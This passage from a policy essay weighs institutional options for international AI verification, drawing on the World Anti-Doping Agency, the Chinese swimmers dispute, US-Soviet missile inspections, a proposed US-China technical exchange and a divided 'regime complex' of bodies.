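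A company accused by a private body would have more options. It could sue for defamation or breach of contract, or take the dispute to arbitration if its contract provides for that. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. If a government acts on the finding, the company can also challenge that action. The FRONTIER Act would let officials and, within limits, the courts review emergency restrictions.

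A government accused by a private body would be worse off. It could complain to the body's own review panel or go to court in the country where the body is based, but neither China nor the United States is likely to take its case to the other's courts. A private verifier that judged governments would need a panel that both sides had helped to choose and whose decisions they had agreed in advance to accept.

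The appeal would also have to be fast. The company that proposed the ".xxx" domain won its case nearly three years after ICANN rejected the domain, then waited another year for approval. In that time, an AI company could finish the disputed training run and release the model. The verifier could ask companies to agree by contract to pause while a panel decides, but only a government could force a company without such a contract to pause.

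## Arrangements between a large agency and a private body

Governments have options besides a treaty agency with its own inspectors and a non-profit that depends on invitations. They can back a private body with a treaty, as they have done in sport. Two rival governments can also inspect each other without an agency, or several existing bodies can share the work.

### A private body backed by a treaty

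The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules on drugs in sport and checks that national agencies and sports federations apply them. The International Olympic Committee founded it in November 1999, the year after customs officers caught the Festina cycling team with a carload of drugs just before the Tour de France. Its founding deed, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Constitutive instrument of Foundation of the World Anti-Doping Agency* (1999), set it up as a foundation in Lausanne under Swiss law. Governments and the Olympic movement each pay half its budget and hold about half the seats on its main boards.

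WADA's central document is the World Anti-Doping Code, which defines violations and penalties. Sports bodies sign it directly, but many governments could not legally bind themselves to a document written by a private organisation. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, solved this with a convention. It took two years to draft, which WADA's director general called a world record for a treaty, according to Sportcal. UNESCO's members adopted it in October 2005, and it took effect in February 2007 (WADA press release, in *2005 UNESCO Konvention gegen Doping im Sport*).

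The convention now has 192 member states. It contains no new anti-doping rules, as *The International Legal Framework for Fighting Doping in Sport* (Pavot, 2025) explains. It commits states to carry out the Code, so a private body's rules apply almost everywhere. States report on their progress every two years, but the convention sets no penalty for poor progress. A month before the next version of the Code was due to take effect, more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it, according to Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026).

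An AI version could develop in the same order. A non-profit would write testing standards and sign up companies, and a short treaty would then commit governments to admit its inspectors. The treaty would give the non-profit the legal right of entry that private auditors lack, and governments would not have to negotiate every technical detail. Trager and colleagues allowed for something similar when they suggested a public-private partnership as one possible form for the IAIO.

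WADA has penalised a great power. In 2019 it banned Russia for four years for tampering with data from the Moscow anti-doping laboratory. The Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal, halved the ban in 2020 but upheld the finding, and Russian athletes competed at the next two Olympics without their flag or anthem. But nobody could take the Russian government itself to court for organising the doping because, as Pavot points out, the convention created no tribunal to judge states.

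The ban worked because sports bodies control the Olympics and nearly every country wants to take part. No government had to penalize Russia or accept a cost to its own economy. AI has no equivalent event. Only governments can close a market to a company's models, so an AI treaty would have to commit them to do that as well as to admit inspectors. The commitment to close markets would be much harder to get.

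### The dispute over the Chinese swimmers

A shared body can lose one country's trust by accepting the word of a rival, as happened in WADA's worst dispute with a government. In early 2021, 23 leading Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug banned in sport. China's anti-doping agency found traces of the drug in their hotel kitchen and decided that they had swallowed it by accident. It did not suspend the swimmers or announce the results. WADA could have appealed to the court in Lausanne but chose not to, and several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in 2024, from The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD.

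WADA then appointed a Swiss lawyer, Eric Cottier, to examine how it had handled the case. According to ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'*, his final report found that the decision not to appeal was reasonable and that there was no sign WADA had favoured China. But the Chinese agency had broken basic rules of procedure, and Cottier called WADA's silence about this "curious". WADA's chief scientist had doubted that a few micrograms in a kitchen could contaminate so many people, but accepted the explanation because he could not disprove it. Cottier thought a case of this size should at least have led to a formal decision to take no action.

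Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth, in *Public enough* (2026), propose a remedy for this kind of failure. They argue that because WADA does so much public work, including making rules, checking compliance and bringing appeals, it should apply a public interest test whenever it uses its discretion, as prosecutors do in many countries. WADA would then have to give reasons for its decisions. A written explanation in 2021 might not have satisfied the US government, but it would have been easier to defend than giving no explanation.

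The United States did not accept Cottier's conclusion, and it has paid no dues since 2023. By November 2026 it owed $11.4 million, with the first $3.6 million withheld under Joe Biden and the rest under Donald Trump (Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million*, 2026). The country lost its seats on WADA's governing bodies because it had not paid. In February Congress made payment conditional on an audit by outside experts, and WADA refused. Its president, Witold Bańka, listed the audits it already undergoes (WTOP News' *At Olympics, anti-doping watchdog WADA rejects audit demand*, 2026). WADA also said there would be chaos if every government attached conditions to its dues (Hindustan Times' *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*).

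A month later, WADA's leaders considered a rule that could have barred officials of non-paying governments from major sporting events. Pells (2026) noted in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials* that it was hard to see how anyone could keep an American president out of an event in his own country. Rahul Gupta, who had held the American seat under Biden, called the idea "ludicrous". WADA can stop an athlete from competing, but it has very little leverage over a government.

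American dues for 2026 were almost $4 million, about 7 per cent of WADA's $56.3 million budget for 2027. The loss could be twice as large, because the Olympic movement matches government payments and may withhold the matching amount. WADA has already cut research funding and left posts empty. Russia is also behind on its dues, and blames sanctions and the banks. But by September WADA had received 88 per cent of what governments owed for the year, and its budget for 2027 is 8.5 per cent higher than for 2026. American athletes must still follow the Code to compete in the Olympics.

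A body with many paying members can survive the loss of its largest national contributor. This would be harder for an AI verifier, because the United States would both help fund it and be home to many of the companies it inspected. If the US government stopped cooperating, the verifier would lose access to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The dispute over the swimmers is also relevant to certification. WADA relies on national agencies to test their own athletes and report honestly, much as the IAIO would rely on national regulators. If an AI verifier cleared a Chinese company based on the Chinese regulator's file, Washington would make the same complaint, and Beijing would make similar complaints about American files.

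WADA has since reduced the host country's role at the Olympics. From January 2027, the host's anti-doping agency may not plan the tests or choose which athletes to test. The executive committee approved this unanimously, though the United States, which hosts the 2028 Summer Games, opposed it, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026). An AI verifier could similarly choose which data centres and training records to examine, even if national inspectors carried out the inspections.

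Gavi, the vaccine partnership, and the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, are weaker models for verification. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, discuss them as ways to pay for poorer countries' access to AI. Both organisations show that a mixed board can run large programmes. But the countries they deal with have a reason to cooperate, because they want vaccines or money, and neither organisation has to look for something that a great power is hiding from its rival.

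### Two states inspecting each other

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They created no agency to check this. Each sent officials to inspect the other's sites, and a joint commission dealt with disputes. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The inspectors first compared each side's declared missiles with what they found at its bases, then watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also make short-notice visits, at first up to 20 a year. A team named the site only after landing in the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to take it there. To make sure nobody was building new missiles, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked vehicles leaving it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The inspections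 continued until 2001.

Direct inspection solves the problem of trust better than any third party could. In the earlier example, Beijing still saw a 17 per cent chance of a violation after a clean report, because it thought the American non-profit was probably captured. If its own equally capable inspectors had made the visit, the figure would have been about 2 per cent. The proposal for whole-lab inspection uses this arrangement for American and Chinese laboratories.

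Missiles were much easier to monitor than AI, however. The guards at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a banned missile, but dozens of AI chips fit in a car, and a whole model can be sent over a network cable. Inspectors living beside a data centre would have to monitor its network connections as well as its gates.

Both governments would also need people who could do the work. The United States set up a new inspection agency in January 1988, before the missile treaty took effect. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government now has an institution with both the technical skill to test AI and the authority to act on the results. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in Washington, but its tests are voluntary, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.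 China has no evaluator with clear authority. The first official US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, did not continue after the American presidency changed hands, which *A Pragmatic Roadmap* attributes mainly to the lack of such institutions.

Countries outside a two-state agreement would lose a seat on a board, and they could also have to rely on one party's intelligence to judge whether the other was complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany had to let Soviet inspectors in because they had American missiles on their soil, but gained no right to inspect anything in the Soviet Union. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, inspections had ended 13 years earlier and no neutral body could investigate. Russia denied the charge,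 and European governments within the missile's range had to rely heavily on American intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

Under a similar AI agreement, Kenya or Brazil would learn only what Washington and Beijing chose to publish. If both governments said the rules were being kept, other countries could probably believe them, because each would normally want to expose the other's cheating. But the two might also agree to overlook something that suited both, such as letting their companies skip an expensive safety test on models sold abroad. A third country would have no inspectors to discover this and no meeting at which to complain. It would still benefit if the agreement prevented a disaster that would have crossed its borders. But the agreement would not restrain a French or Emirati company unless that company's government joined too.

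### A technical exchange only

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, July 2026) proposes that American and Chinese experts meet regularly to exchange methods for testing models and reducing their risks, which is much less than mutual inspection. The first topics would be cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The meetings would not cover export controls, China's policy of publishing its models' weights, or Chinese access to American models.

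In the exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose, each side would describe its safety measures and copy any of the other's that it found useful. They insist that this should not be a negotiation, in which one side adopts a measure because the other has promised to do the same. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which each country thought was in its own interest anyway. Limits on releasing models might come up later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

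An exchange like this could start immediately and reveal few secrets. It would also help Chinese and American testers measure the same danger in the same way, which they may not do now. But it helps only with precautions that a country would take alone if it knew how, so it would not help with a company that would slow down only if its rivals did. MacCarthy and Schonander would probably answer that the two governments are not ready for more, and the talks described earlier suggest they are right.

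### Several bodies dividing the work

In 2024, when the idea of an "IAEA for AI" was less than a year old, Klein and Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that the search for a single institution had already faded. They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping organisations with no one in charge. In climate policy, for example, one treaty sets general aims, a scientific panel assesses the evidence, separate funds pay poorer countries, and the World Bank and groups of cities run their own programmes.

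Klein and Patrick gave three reasons for dividing the work on AI. The work involves several tasks that have to progress at the same time, such as assessing the science and regulating military uses. Each task can have its own membership, so all countries can discuss principles while a smaller group adopts stricter rules. Informal groups can also start without a treaty. They acknowledged two drawbacks. Without a coordinator, the bodies may duplicate some tasks and leave others undone, and a government that dislikes one body can go to another or found its own. The organisation in Shanghai may turn out to be an example of the second drawback.

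Dividing the work can also protect its quality, as in anti-doping. WADA writes the rules, but the International Testing Agency (ITA), a separate foundation created in 2018, tests athletes for many federations and at the Olympics. The ITA says its founding principles kept WADA out of its operations, because WADA has to judge whether testing organisations follow the Code. Accredited laboratories analyse the samples, and the court in Lausanne hears appeals.

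In AI, an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio already assesses the science. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition of its report, advised by a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). The UN's new scientific panel does similar work.

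The national AI institutes' measurement network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul with companies and civil society groups to compare tools and discuss the difficulty of testing AI agents. They also completed their first best-practice guide, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

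This makes it easier for one country to understand another's tests, but the network does not inspect companies, license models or judge governments. China is not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret. They think their exchange could eventually grow into a wider network of government experts.

| Job | Who does part of it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | The institutes' network, for test methods; private standards bodies; the EU, for its own market | Limits that bind both the United States and China |
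| Monitoring | The two scientific panels; Epoch AI, for large data centres | Compulsory reports shared across borders |
| Verifying | National institutes and METR, mostly by invitation; the European Commission, under EU law | A right of entry in every country with frontier laboratories |
| Judging compliance | National regulators and courts; the European Commission | Anyone with authority to judge a state |
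| Enforcing | Individual governments and the EU | An agreement to act together |

Most of the gaps are in the last three rows, where the work requires governments to give up some control. Dividing the work is useful because it lets governments do the easier jobs first, but they can also point to those jobs while leaving the harder ones undone. Another forum for discussion would fill none of these gaps.

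### Does a small start grow?

Supporters of modest arrangements often hope that these will lead to stronger ones, and the history of anti-doping is somewhat encouraging. The private body came first, and governments adopted a treaty to support it within six years. In a declaration signed in Copenhagen from 2003 onwards, governments said they intended to have a convention in force by the 2006 Winter Olympics, and they missed that date by only a year.

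But the treaty has hardly grown since then. The Russian scandal showed that a state could organise doping without any treaty body holding it responsible, and UNESCO has been considering amendments or an additional protocol since 2015. According to Pavot, none has succeeded, though an expert group is still working on them. WADA strengthened its compliance programme in 2018 with audits and site visits. WADA's ability to punish Russian sport may have made a stronger treaty seem less urgent, but it is at least as likely that governments did not want a tribunal that could judge them.

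Nuclear safety followed a similar course. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, five years after plant operators founded WANO, their private association. Under the convention, governments review one another's reports, but nobody has a right to inspect a plant. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed stricter binding rules for reactors. The United States and Russia were among the countries opposed, and in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration.

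The FATF, the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 set up without a treaty in 1989, is a better example of growth. Klein and Patrick note that the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council came to accept its standards. Banks avoid countries on its blacklist, so a bad assessment harms even countries that never agreed to its rules. China joined in 2007. The FATF gained influence because other countries needed its founders' banks. A coalition of large AI markets could gain influence over companies in the same way, but a network that only exchanges test methods has nothing comparable to withhold.

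Starting with private verification of AI could well reduce the pressure to create a public body. A company that has METR's staff in its offices can tell legislators that outsiders already check its work. Some supporters of informal cooperation also want it to stay informal. MacCarthy and Schonander say that any global forum growing out of their exchange should be "rigidly non-regulatory", so even if their plan succeeded completely, it would not produce an inspectorate.

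Yet waiting for governments does not necessarily keep pressure on them either. Governments have never had a private inspectorate for biological weapons to use as an excuse for inaction, and they still have not created a public one more than 50 years after the convention that banned the weapons. A private AI verifier would at least develop methods and train inspectors that a later agency could use. It would also learn which companies refused it access, and if it published the refusals, legislators would have evidence that voluntary access was not enough.

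The founders could also make the private stage temporary. Contracts with companies could expire after three years and transfer the auditors' access, equipment and records to a public body if governments created one. Governments that helped to pay for the verifier could promise to decide by a fixed date whether to give it legal powers, as governments did for anti-doping in Copenhagen. Britain, Canada or Germany might keep such a promise. A right to enter American and Chinese laboratories would still require the consent of both governments. A few successful years of private auditing would not remove their main reason for refusing, which is that each wants to keep its work secret from the other.
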